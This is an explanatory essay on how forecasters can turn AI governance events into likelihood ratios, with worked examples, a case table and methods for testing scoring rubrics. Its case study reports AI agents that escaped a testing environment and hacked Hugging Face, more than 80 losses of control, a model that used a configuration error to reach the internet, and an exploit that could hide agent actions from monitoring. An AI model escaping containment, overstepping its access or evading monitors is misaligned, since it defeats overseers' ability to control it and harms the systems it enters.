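Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. An AI system then causes a serious incident, which she gives a ratio of 1.5. The government responds with a strict new law, which she gives a ratio of 0.8.

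after the incident: 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167, or 14.3%

after the response: 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.133, or 11.8%

The law strengthens the constraints on AI and lowers her forecast by 2.5 points. But her forecast is still higher after the law than it was before the incident, so anyone who compares only those two forecasts may conclude that the law failed or made things worse.

Her estimate after the law should be compared with what it would have been after the incident if the government had done nothing. That figure is higher than 14.3%, because she had already allowed for a possible response when she arrived at 14.3%. If she thought a response had an even chance, inaction would have raised her estimate to 16.8%, and the law leaves it 5 percentage points lower than that.

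The 0.8 has to be the ratio for somebody who already knows about the incident, so she can't take it from a survey that asked about the law years in advance.

She should also check that multiplying her odds by 1.5 isn't too much for the incident. The workshop's participants gave an 80% chance to a moderate AI catastrophe by 2030, with a low threshold for what counted as one. A forecaster at 10% who agreed with them couldn't consistently go above 12.5% when it happened, because an 80% chance of ending up at 12.5% already accounts for her whole 10%. Multiplying her odds by 1.5 would take her to 14.3%, which is consistent only if she had thought the incident at most 70% likely. When people widely expect some kind of incident, they learn most from its details, such as how early it came and how the company behaved.

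### Counting the same news three times

Suppose a government announces an AI inspectorate, then appoints a director, and then publishes the inspectorate's procedures. A rubric gives each event a likelihood ratio of 0.9. If the three events were independent evidence, a forecaster who started at 10% would multiply her odds by 0.9 three times and end at 7.5%. But if she assumed the inspectorate would become operational when she scored the announcement, she has already counted the appointment and the procedures, and should stay at the 9.1% she reached after the announcement.

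The general rule for two events is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

The last term is the likelihood ratio for B once A is known. A government that has announced an inspectorate will almost certainly appoint someone to run it, whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the ratio for the appointment is close to 1.

A forecaster with more doubts could spread the same update over the three dates, as she would for the stages of a law, but she would still end at about 9.1%.

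Bad news can be repeated in the same way. A security failure at an AI company may lead to a disclosure, an outside report, a Senate hearing and a lawsuit, all about the same few days.

### Rules for combining events

The following rules are a proposal. They apply the arithmetic above to a list of events that a forecaster is following.

1. Group the events by common cause before scoring any of them. A useful test is whether an event would probably have happened anyway if the earlier one hadn't. The groups will never be entirely separate, because more capable AI systems make incidents, warnings and laws all more likely.
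2. Score each event given the ones she already knows about, in the order in which she learned of them. This can differ from the order in which they happened.
3. After each event, write down what she expects next. If she gives a 90% chance to a Senate hearing after a breach and 5% to a federal law, the hearing should barely move her and the law should move her a lot.
4. When somebody undoes an event, take back the update.

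The fourth rule applies to odds, not percentage points. Suppose a forecaster gave a law a ratio of 0.9, which lowered her estimate from 10% to 9.1%, and unrelated bad news has since raised it to 20%. If the legislature repeals the law, she should divide her current odds by 0.9, which raises her estimate to 21.7%. Adding back the original 0.9 percentage points would raise it to only 20.9%.

When a law is repealed, a forecaster should reverse only the part of her update that depended on the law staying in force. The law no longer constrains anybody, but she may still have learned something lasting from the fact that a legislature once passed it. If she always thought the law might be repealed, her original update was smaller, so she has less to reverse.

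### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

In July 2026, experimental AI agents escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

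Congress soon responded to the breach. On 10 September, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation of OpenAI. Senators from both parties sent the company separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). At the end of the month, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, at which the breach "loomed large" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the breach, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. A tracker could log these as five governance events in three weeks, but they all responded to one breach, and none had yet changed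 what OpenAI was required to do.

The table starts in July with a prior of 10%. All the ratios are illustrative. The "alone" column is for a forecaster who knows about the breach but none of the other events, and the "in the chain" column is for one who knows about everything in the rows above.

| When the news came | Event | Effect on forecast | Alone | In the chain | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
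| July | Breach of Hugging Face | Raises | 1.25 | 1.25 | Starts the chain |
| August | OpenAI's first pause | Lowers | 0.99 | 0.99 | Reaction to the breach |
| August to November | EU information requests | Lowers | 0.99 | 0.99 | Powers scheduled since 2024, though incidents shaped the questions |
| September | Senate investigation, queries and hearing | Lowers | 0.99 | 1.00 | Predictable reaction to the breach |
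| 25 September | More incidents at OpenAI | Raises | 1.05 | 1.02 | Same weak containment |
| 25 September | OpenAI's second pause | Lowers | 0.97 | 0.98 | Reaction to the new incidents, by a company that had paused before |
| 25 September | US–China agreement to share information | Lowers | 0.99 | 0.99 | Mostly separate |
| 26 September | Trump says the US won't be "putting on brakes" | Raises | 1.01 | 1.00 | Restates a known position |
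| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Lowers | 0.98 | 0.99 | Same caution as the second pause |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Lowers | 0.99 | 0.99 | Partly a reaction to the incidents |
| 30 September to October | FTC investigation and document demands | Lowers | 0.98 | 0.99 | Opened in the summer, perhaps for other reasons |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Lowers | 0.99 | 1.00 | Builds on the Accord |
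| 9 October | Task force calls incident reporting mandatory | Lowers | 0.98 | 0.99 | Reaction to a separate Anthropic incident |
| 23 October | OpenAI discloses that training has resumed | Raises | 1.02 | 1.01 | Undoes part of the second pause |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lowers | 0.98 | 0.99 | Mostly the same breach |
| 16 November | Complaint reveals over 80 losses of control | Raises | 1.10 | 1.03 | Same weak containment, but more of it |
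| 3 December | Deadlines for the Accord | Lowers | 0.99 | 0.99 | Makes the Accord more likely to work |

The table leaves out the November elections and the new outline of the FRONTIER Act because voters had many other reasons for their choices and both events were already scored in the earlier example about pre-emption.

OpenAI's pauses show how conflicting dates can lead to double counting. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts two pauses and dates the first to July, whereas OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August. A tracker that treated the July and August dates as separate pauses could record three in total.

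The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, but it lasted only 11 days (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks anyone giving OpenAI credit for a continuing pause was mistaken.

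A forecaster shouldn't reverse the whole update when the pause ends, though, because OpenAI used the time to improve its security. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws and blocked internet access during training. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. In the table, the pause gets 0.98 and its end gets 1.01, and the combined 0.99 reflects the better security.

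Forecasters can't tell whether the reporting requirement of 9 October exists yet, even though it sounds like the strongest federal act on the list. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had to disclose and fix security incidents, after Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. But the announcement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that eight days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, described the visa incident in an interview as a reason for considering mandatory reporting. Even 0.99 may therefore give the requirement too much credit.

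California's lawsuit needs two rows because it contains two kinds of news. As a legal action, it is moderately good news about enforcement. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order to stop unsafe testing would matter far more, though no court has ruled yet.

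The complaint is also evidence that containment is weak. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number might justify a score of 1.10 for someone who had heard only about the Hugging Face incident. It should count for less with most forecasters, who by November had heard about several more incidents and should already have suspected that such failures were common.

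Political statements get almost no weight in the table. Trump had long opposed slowing AI, so his remark about brakes was expected. The same goes for Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently and called AI development a national emergency, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A statement is better evidence when it departs from what the speaker has said before. Clayton's comment that companies are responsible when their products hack websites was mildly surprising from this administration, so a forecaster could reasonably raise her estimate of the chance of new rules.

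### How another scorer would differ

The three rows about containment failures multiply to 1.31 in the chain, which raises the forecast from 10% to 12.7%. The other rows multiply to 0.90, which lowers it to 11.7%. As in the simpler example, constraints have become stronger, but the forecast is still higher than it was before the breach.

Multiplying the "alone" column gives 12.1%, which looks close enough only because two mistakes nearly cancel. Multiplying counts the same weak containment several times, giving a combined factor of 1.44 instead of 1.31, and the same official and corporate caution several times, giving 0.86 instead of 0.90. Someone who tracks governance events and gets her view of the incidents elsewhere would make only the second mistake.

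A second scorer could accept all the rules but disagree about the numbers. Suppose she had expected something like the breach and thinks the world was lucky to see the weakness before the models could do more harm, so she gives the breach a ratio of 1.10. She also thinks the responses matter twice as much, because bipartisan anger makes a strong law likely, so she squares each of their ratios. She ends at 9.5%, below where she started.

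A third scorer might think that the companies and officials did only what public pressure forced them to do and will stop when it fades. He gives all the responses 1.00 and stays at 12.7%.

None of the three scorers is being unreasonable. The gap between 9.5% and 12.7% is much larger than the effect of any single governance event in the table, and most of it comes from how they score the breach and whether they think the responses will last. The second scorer's claim that she expected the breach would be easier to believe if she had written down her expectation before July. The disagreement about the responses should narrow in 2027, when we see whether the new Congress passes a frontier AI law. AP reported in early December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what such a law should contain.

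### When coverage is a poor guide to size

People learn about most of these events from the news, and heavy coverage can make a small event seem large, but a breach reported in twenty articles is still one event.

In November 2026 the biggest technology policy story in the United States was a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned over security concerns about a personal relationship and returned 11 days later. Lau and colleagues lead their monthly roundup with it. Their shorter items include a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act and a new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and inform Congress's response. The FRONTIER Act matters much more to a forecast of loss of control than who runs Nvidia.

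During the scandal, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. It also put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. A forecaster should score both as changes to export controls, with ratios close to 1, and give the scandal itself no weight.

Coverage can also make legislation more likely. AP reported that the scandal had added to the sense of urgency in Congress about AI, and in a September poll 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This effect belongs in the probability that a law will pass. Suppose a federal law would lower a forecaster's risk estimate from 10% to 9.4%, and the publicity makes the law five percentage points more likely to pass. The publicity should then lower the estimate by 0.03 percentage points, regardless of the amount of coverage.

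Incident counts are especially misleading when reporting improves. Suppose AI companies have ten containment failures a month and disclose 20% of them, so the public hears about two. If a new law raises disclosure to 60%, the public hears about six. Reported failures have tripled although the danger hasn't increased, and the law is probably making things safer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found those cases through a broad review after July, and a company that never looked would have nothing to report. OpenAI has complained that California singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found, and NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed hacking by their systems.

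Even officials can respond more to vivid events than to dangerous ones. The 20 visa applications prompted a White House statement about national security, although the State Department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised. The exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring seems far more relevant to loss of control, but it was mentioned near the end of a news report about something else.

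As a safeguard, a forecaster can write one sentence for each event about which rule or practice changed and for whom. If she can't, she should score the event 1.00 unless it revealed something new about the danger.

### When a forecast triggers the regulation

Forecasts can cause governance events as well as draw on them. AP's account of the pressure on Congress quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is a one-in-four chance of AI going "really, really badly". If legislators pass a law partly because they believe him, a forecaster who has already taken his estimate into account shouldn't treat their vote as independent evidence that the risk is high.

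In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes tying regulation directly to risk forecasts. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the estimates crossed a threshold, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing further frontier development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck thinks regulators would clearly have to act if the chance of extinction within a year exceeded 10%, and leaves other thresholds to later analysis.

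He argues that existing policies often wait until a model has shown a dangerous capability, which may be too late. He accepts that the best human forecasters still beat the best models, and wants human forecasts to supplement the models until that changes.

A forecast can become wrong because regulators act on it. Suppose the risk over the next year is 12% if development continues and 4% if regulators pause it, and they will pause it whenever the published forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% is too high, because it triggers the pause and the risk falls to 4%. Any forecast of 10% or less is too low, because development continues and the risk is 12%. The forecasters therefore can't honestly publish any figure for the overall risk.

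Abaluck's design avoids this by asking for the risk if current and planned work continues, so the answer is 12% whether or not a pause follows. But such a forecast doesn't show which intervention would help. Abaluck agrees that regulators would ideally know how the risk changes under each possible policy, and says these forecasts would depend heavily on the policy's details.

A pause under this scheme would be a very confounded event for outsiders. In the same example, suppose an outside forecaster had put the risk at 5% without seeing the models' estimates. Regulators then announce the pause, and she learns the models' 12% figure. If she trusts the models, she now believes that the risk was more than twice her estimate and that the pause has cut it by two-thirds, so she moves from 5% to 4%. Someone who had already seen the models' estimates would move from 12% to 4%. A rubric based on the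 outside forecaster's reaction would score the pause as a minor event, although it removed eight points of risk.

Double counting could also occur inside the system. Abaluck wants the models to use prices from public prediction markets as an input. Traders who see a pause may conclude that insiders have found something alarming and push those prices up. The higher prices would then raise the models' own forecasts and prolong the pause, even though nobody had learned anything new. One solution would be to exclude from the models' inputs any price movement that follows a regulatory announcement.

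Companies would have a strong reason to hide bad news from a system that could stop their work. Abaluck proposes heavy civil penalties, loss of permission to train or release models, criminal liability for deliberate concealment, and audits to check that the forecasting models receive complete information. This worry is realistic, since California alleges that OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, though it hasn't proved this in court. Under Abaluck's scheme, a forecast that fell from 11% to 9% just before a planned release could mean the company had made its model safer or had stopped writing things down. Auditors should find out which before anyone lowers their own forecast.

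## How can a scoring rubric be tested?

Comparing forecasts with what happened, the usual way to test a forecasting method, won't work for scores about an AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the Illinois audit law lowered the risk by half a percentage point or not at all. If one does happen, it will be too late to improve the rubric, and a single catastrophe still wouldn't show whether the right ratio was 0.94 or 0.99.

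### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think there is a more fundamental problem than the long wait for outcomes. They consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that an estimated probability of human extinction from AI is right, and conclude that no method works.

A forecaster of AI risk has no similar cases to point to, whereas an insurer has past car accidents. We can learn very little from animal extinctions and the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The forecaster also has no theory as trustworthy as the one astronomers use for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the danger from huge asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, but the unknowns in AI concern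 technology and governance, which nobody can model as reliably.

That leaves her judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show that such a record proves little about rare events. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both alike and the number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than anybody has made.

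They also cite how widely the estimates vary. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

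Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing the use of these forecasts in public policy. They don't object to companies or academics using them, but think a government needs reasons it can explain before it restricts what people may do. They would prefer governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary.

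Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made a related case in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state how large. Once somebody writes a number down, others can explain why theirs is higher or lower. Economists have tracked inflation expectations this way for decades.

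Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to get reliable answers about very low probabilities, and that officials find it easier to rely on an analyst's reasons than on an unexplained number from a crowd. Exposing a disagreement also doesn't settle it. When his institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, their forecasts were about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected that learning the answer to the most useful short-term question would narrow the gap by only about one point.

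### Which parts of a rubric can fail a test

A rubric of likelihood ratios doesn't require anyone to defend a prior, so part of the objection doesn't apply. The ratios themselves are more open to the objection, since each one depends on a claim about how probable an event would be if catastrophe were coming.

But most of the assumptions behind a ratio are more ordinary than that. The proposed 0.94 for the Illinois law rests on four assumptions: that developers will hire auditors in 2028, that the auditors will find real failings, that the developers will then change something, and that the change will make a catastrophe less likely. People should be able to check the first three within a few years, but they can't check the last. A test can therefore show that a score is wrong, for instance because the audits never happened, but can't confirm it.

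Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are worthwhile because such events are common enough for forecasters to build up a record. However, they warn that a question's wording can make a milestone sound more important than it is. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question was about graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% and thought it meant little for policy.

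### Do independent scorers agree?

The cheapest test is to give the same events to two people, have them apply the rubric without talking to each other, and compare the results. The share of identical scores is a poor measure because scorers can match by luck. Suppose each of them marks 90 out of 100 events as lowering the risk, which is plausible when most of the list is mildly good news. They would match on about 82 events even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

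kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two scorers matched on 84 of 100 events, and 82 matches were expected by chance, kappa would be 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. A reported agreement rate of 84% would be accurate even though the rubric had barely improved agreement beyond chance.

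Wang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 76% of their 480 judgements about the White House commitments. If each scorer awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa was roughly 0.51, which researchers usually call moderate. The scorers were making yes-or-no choices about published documents, which is easier than choosing between 0.94 and 0.97.

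Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice for ratios or for more than two scorers. It follows the same logic but allows missing scores and gives small disagreements less weight than large ones. The scorers should apply it to the logarithms of their ratios, so that halving the odds is as far from no change as doubling them.

Measuring scorers' agreement separately for facts, direction and size helps locate the source of a disagreement. If scorers agree that a law is binding and covers frontier developers, but give it scores anywhere from 0.85 to 0.99, the definitions are working but the instructions on size need revision. If they disagree about whether the law covers models in testing, someone needs to recheck its text.

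Agreement doesn't prove that the scorers are right, because they may share a mistake, especially if they are language models. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can predict the effects of policy, describes an earlier system that recommended policies. Its choices matched the most popular choice among five simulated experts in 14 of 15 cases. But the experts were language models too, and the researchers say that only a study with people could show whether the system matches human judgement. In another check, a language model sorted 57 cases into seven kinds of governance failure. It matched the researchers' own labels 56% of the time, with a kappa of just 0.32.

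### Do the scores predict what happens next?

Each score implies something about the next few years, so a scorer can write down dated predictions when she assigns it. These would suit events from late 2026:

| Event | Prediction to record | What a "no" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | All six companies hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The promise got too much credit |
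| EU powers over general-purpose models | The Commission opens formal proceedings against a developer by 31 January 2027 | The regulator is less firm than it looked |
| New York RAISE Act | A large developer pays a penalty by the end of 2028 | Weak enforcement, unless developers are obeying the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | A developer publicly delays or changes a release because of an audit by the end of 2029 | The audits aren't changing what companies do |

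The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The forecaster who followed the Accord thought it two-thirds likely that all six companies would hire auditors on time. If they do, her score is (2/3 − 1)² = 0.11. If any company doesn't, her score is (2/3 − 0)² = 0.44.

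One score reveals almost nothing, since sensible forecasts often miss. The test needs an average over many questions, and a rival to beat. The rival could be the same forecaster working without the rubric, or a crude rule such as "every deadline slips". Suppose the rubric improves the average score by 0.05, and the difference on a single question typically swings by about 0.25 either way. Then about 70 separate questions would give the rubric a 95% chance of coming out ahead. A small group could manage that in two or three years, which is a long way from a trillion forecasts. (Five questions about the same breach wouldn't count as five, for the reasons that apply to linked events.)

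Predicting audits and penalties accurately doesn't show that the audits make anyone safer, since a lenient auditor can also complete an audit. The last row of the table therefore covers whether releases changed.

### Do old scores survive repeal and neglect?

Governments and companies often withdraw constraints. A rubric's original scores should account for that possibility, and anyone who kept those scores can check whether they did.

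The check relies on the same averaging rule as any other update. If the original scores were fair, later corrections should roughly cancel out, because some constraints will last better than expected and others worse. Suppose a scorer has 20 old events, each of which would lower her forecast by 0.1 percentage points if the constraint held. She gave each a 60% chance of holding, so she took off 0.06 points for each. If 12 hold, she takes off another 0.04 points for each of them, a total of 0.48. She adds back 0.06 points for each of the eight that fail, which is also 0.48. But if only six hold, she adds back 0.84 points and takes off only 0.24, so her rubric gave the constraints too much credit when they were new.

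It would be easy to bias this test by accident. People remember the reversals, such as Anthropic's pause pledge or Colorado's AI Act, and a list of only those would make any rubric appear to overrate constraints. The scorer has to include every constraint she scored, including those that took effect as planned, like the EU's powers over model providers, which began on the date set two years earlier. She also has to look for policies that are no longer followed, because a company that stops following its own policy won't announce it, while a repeal makes the news. Checks after six months, one year and two years would catch much of this, including quiet revisions like xAI's, provided that nobody edits the original entries.

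### A trial on the 2023 workshop

Enough time has passed to score some of the forecasts from the 2023 workshop. Aldred gives the participants' median probabilities but no detailed rules for deciding the answers, so whoever scores the forecasts has to choose how to interpret each question.

Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. Executive Order 14110 imposed such a duty less than six months after Aldred published the forecasts, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The result depends on what the question meant:

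| Reading of the question | Answer | Brier score for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A federal reporting duty existed at some time before 2026 | Yes | 0.72 |
| A federal reporting duty was in force at the start of 2026 | No | 0.02 |
| Congress had passed a law requiring reports | No | 0.02 |
| A developer had reported a run above the order's threshold | Not public | – |

The same forecast therefore looks either poor or excellent, with one score 32 times the other. If "by 2026" means by the end of that year, scorers can also disagree about whether California's law counts, because it requires developers to report serious incidents but not training runs.

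Both of the main readings are reasonable, but they test different things. Someone who wants to know how quickly governments can act should ask whether the duty ever existed. On that reading, the participants underestimated the chance that the US government would act, though events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Someone estimating the risk up to 2100 should care more about whether the duty lasted, and would have been wrong to treat the duty as permanent.

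The other forecast was about companies. Participants gave a 50% chance that, before 2027, three of the largest developers would jointly commit in a statement to "constrain capabilities development or deployment". By early December 2026 there were three candidates:

| Candidate | Did three large developers take part? | Was it a joint statement? | Did they commit to constrain AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
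| Commitments at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | Yes, among 16 companies | Yes, though governments organised and published it | Only if they couldn't keep risks below limits they chose themselves |
| Replies to Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier, September 2026 | Three company leaders spoke in favour | No | Not jointly, and Elon Musk promised nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | They agreed to checks, with no limit on what they build or release |

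The Seoul commitments probably make the answer "yes" on a literal reading. The companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, which is a commitment to constrain development even if they are unlikely to invoke it. But Aldred presents the forecast as evidence about whether developers would coordinate to slow the race. By December they had made no joint promise to do that, so a rubric that took "yes" as proof of a slowdown would be badly wrong.

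A 50% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, regardless of the wording. A scorer who puts 50% on every hard question will never be badly wrong, but others will learn little from her record.

Other questions have the same weakness. The workshop put about 25% on Sam Altman publicly taking a stance against AI racing by 2025. He endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026, which was too late, but people could disagree about whether his earlier remarks count. After the agents' break-ins of 2026, scoring the 80% forecast of a moderate AI catastrophe by 2030 could depend on whether hacking a software platform counts as the "disaster" the definition requires.

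The question writers could have settled most of these arguments in advance by saying who decides, whether a later reversal changes the answer, and what would fall just short of counting. For the joint statement, they could have added that a promise to stop only under conditions the company itself sets is not enough.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered AI progress, energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. None of the reported results concerns AI laws or company promises, so they are only indirect evidence about governance forecasts.

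Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The 2023 workshop also underestimated progress. It gave open-source developers a 45% chance of matching GPT-4 by 2027, and they had done so by early 2025. Forecasters expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than there has been, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

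Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

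Most AI governance bills die and many deadlines slip, so forecasts based on a rubric could earn good Brier scores just by predicting little change. They should have to beat a "no change" forecast on the same questions before anyone credits the rubric with insight. The tournament also suggests using several scorers, because the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

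Its most important result for testing a rubric is a missing correlation. The participants who did best on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did worst. A scorer with an excellent record on audits, fines and deadlines has therefore earned trust on audits, fines and deadlines. The record gives little reason to prefer her estimate of extinction. (With 38 questions, the institute may also have been unable to separate skill from luck very well. Many more questions resolve in 2030.)

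### What GPS-Bench measures

GPS-Bench, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, is the largest attempt so far to check predictions about AI policy against what happened. It tests language models, but a human scorer could answer the same questions. The researchers collected 1,233 laws, bills and other governance instruments, and people labelled 679 cases, with evidence for each label. A separate language model labelled a further 4,235 records, which the researchers used for training but not in the main tests. Models could learn from cases before 2024 and had to predict cases from 2024 onwards.

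The benchmark asks whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each of them.

| Task | Simple baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pass? | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone | 0.80 from a description of the bill, 0.89 with the events that led up to it |
| Whom does it affect? | About 0.25, from naming everyone | 0.39 |
| Does it help or harm them? | 0.39, from always giving the commoner answer | 0.77 |

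The score for passage is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because only 14 of the 558 AI-related bills that the researchers found in the last six Congresses became law, so always predicting failure would be right 97% of the time. The other two rows use F1, which rises when a model finds more of the right answers and falls when it raises more false alarms. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

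The results for predicting passage are much less impressive than the 0.89 suggests. A model given a description of the bill did worse than a rule based only on where the bill came from. When the model was also given the preceding events, it beat the rule by only 0.03. Models given only the titles of US bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than giving the same answer every time. Le and colleagues used titles for that test because the summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills.

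Models were better at predicting who gains and who loses, scoring roughly twice the baseline. They did best when they considered all the actors together. Splitting the task among simulated actors, each judging its own interests, lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.65.

Models may also remember the outcomes they are supposed to predict. The main model's training data officially ended in September 2021, yet it could recall four of six facts from 2023 or later. A cleaner test needs outcomes that nobody knows yet. The researchers have therefore stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures and will mark them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Anyone with a rubric could likewise store predictions about this autumn's events.

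In the benchmark, models also predict how a policy will work and what it will change in the world, including safety, but Le and colleagues don't score those answers. The scored answers don't include how large an effect is, and nothing in the benchmark measures the chance of a catastrophe.

Its labels for help and harm are no substitute, because they describe effects on an actor's own interests. If a law made a developer hold back a dangerous model for six months, the developer would lose sales, so the correct label would be "harm". But someone forecasting loss of control might consider the same delay the law's greatest benefit.
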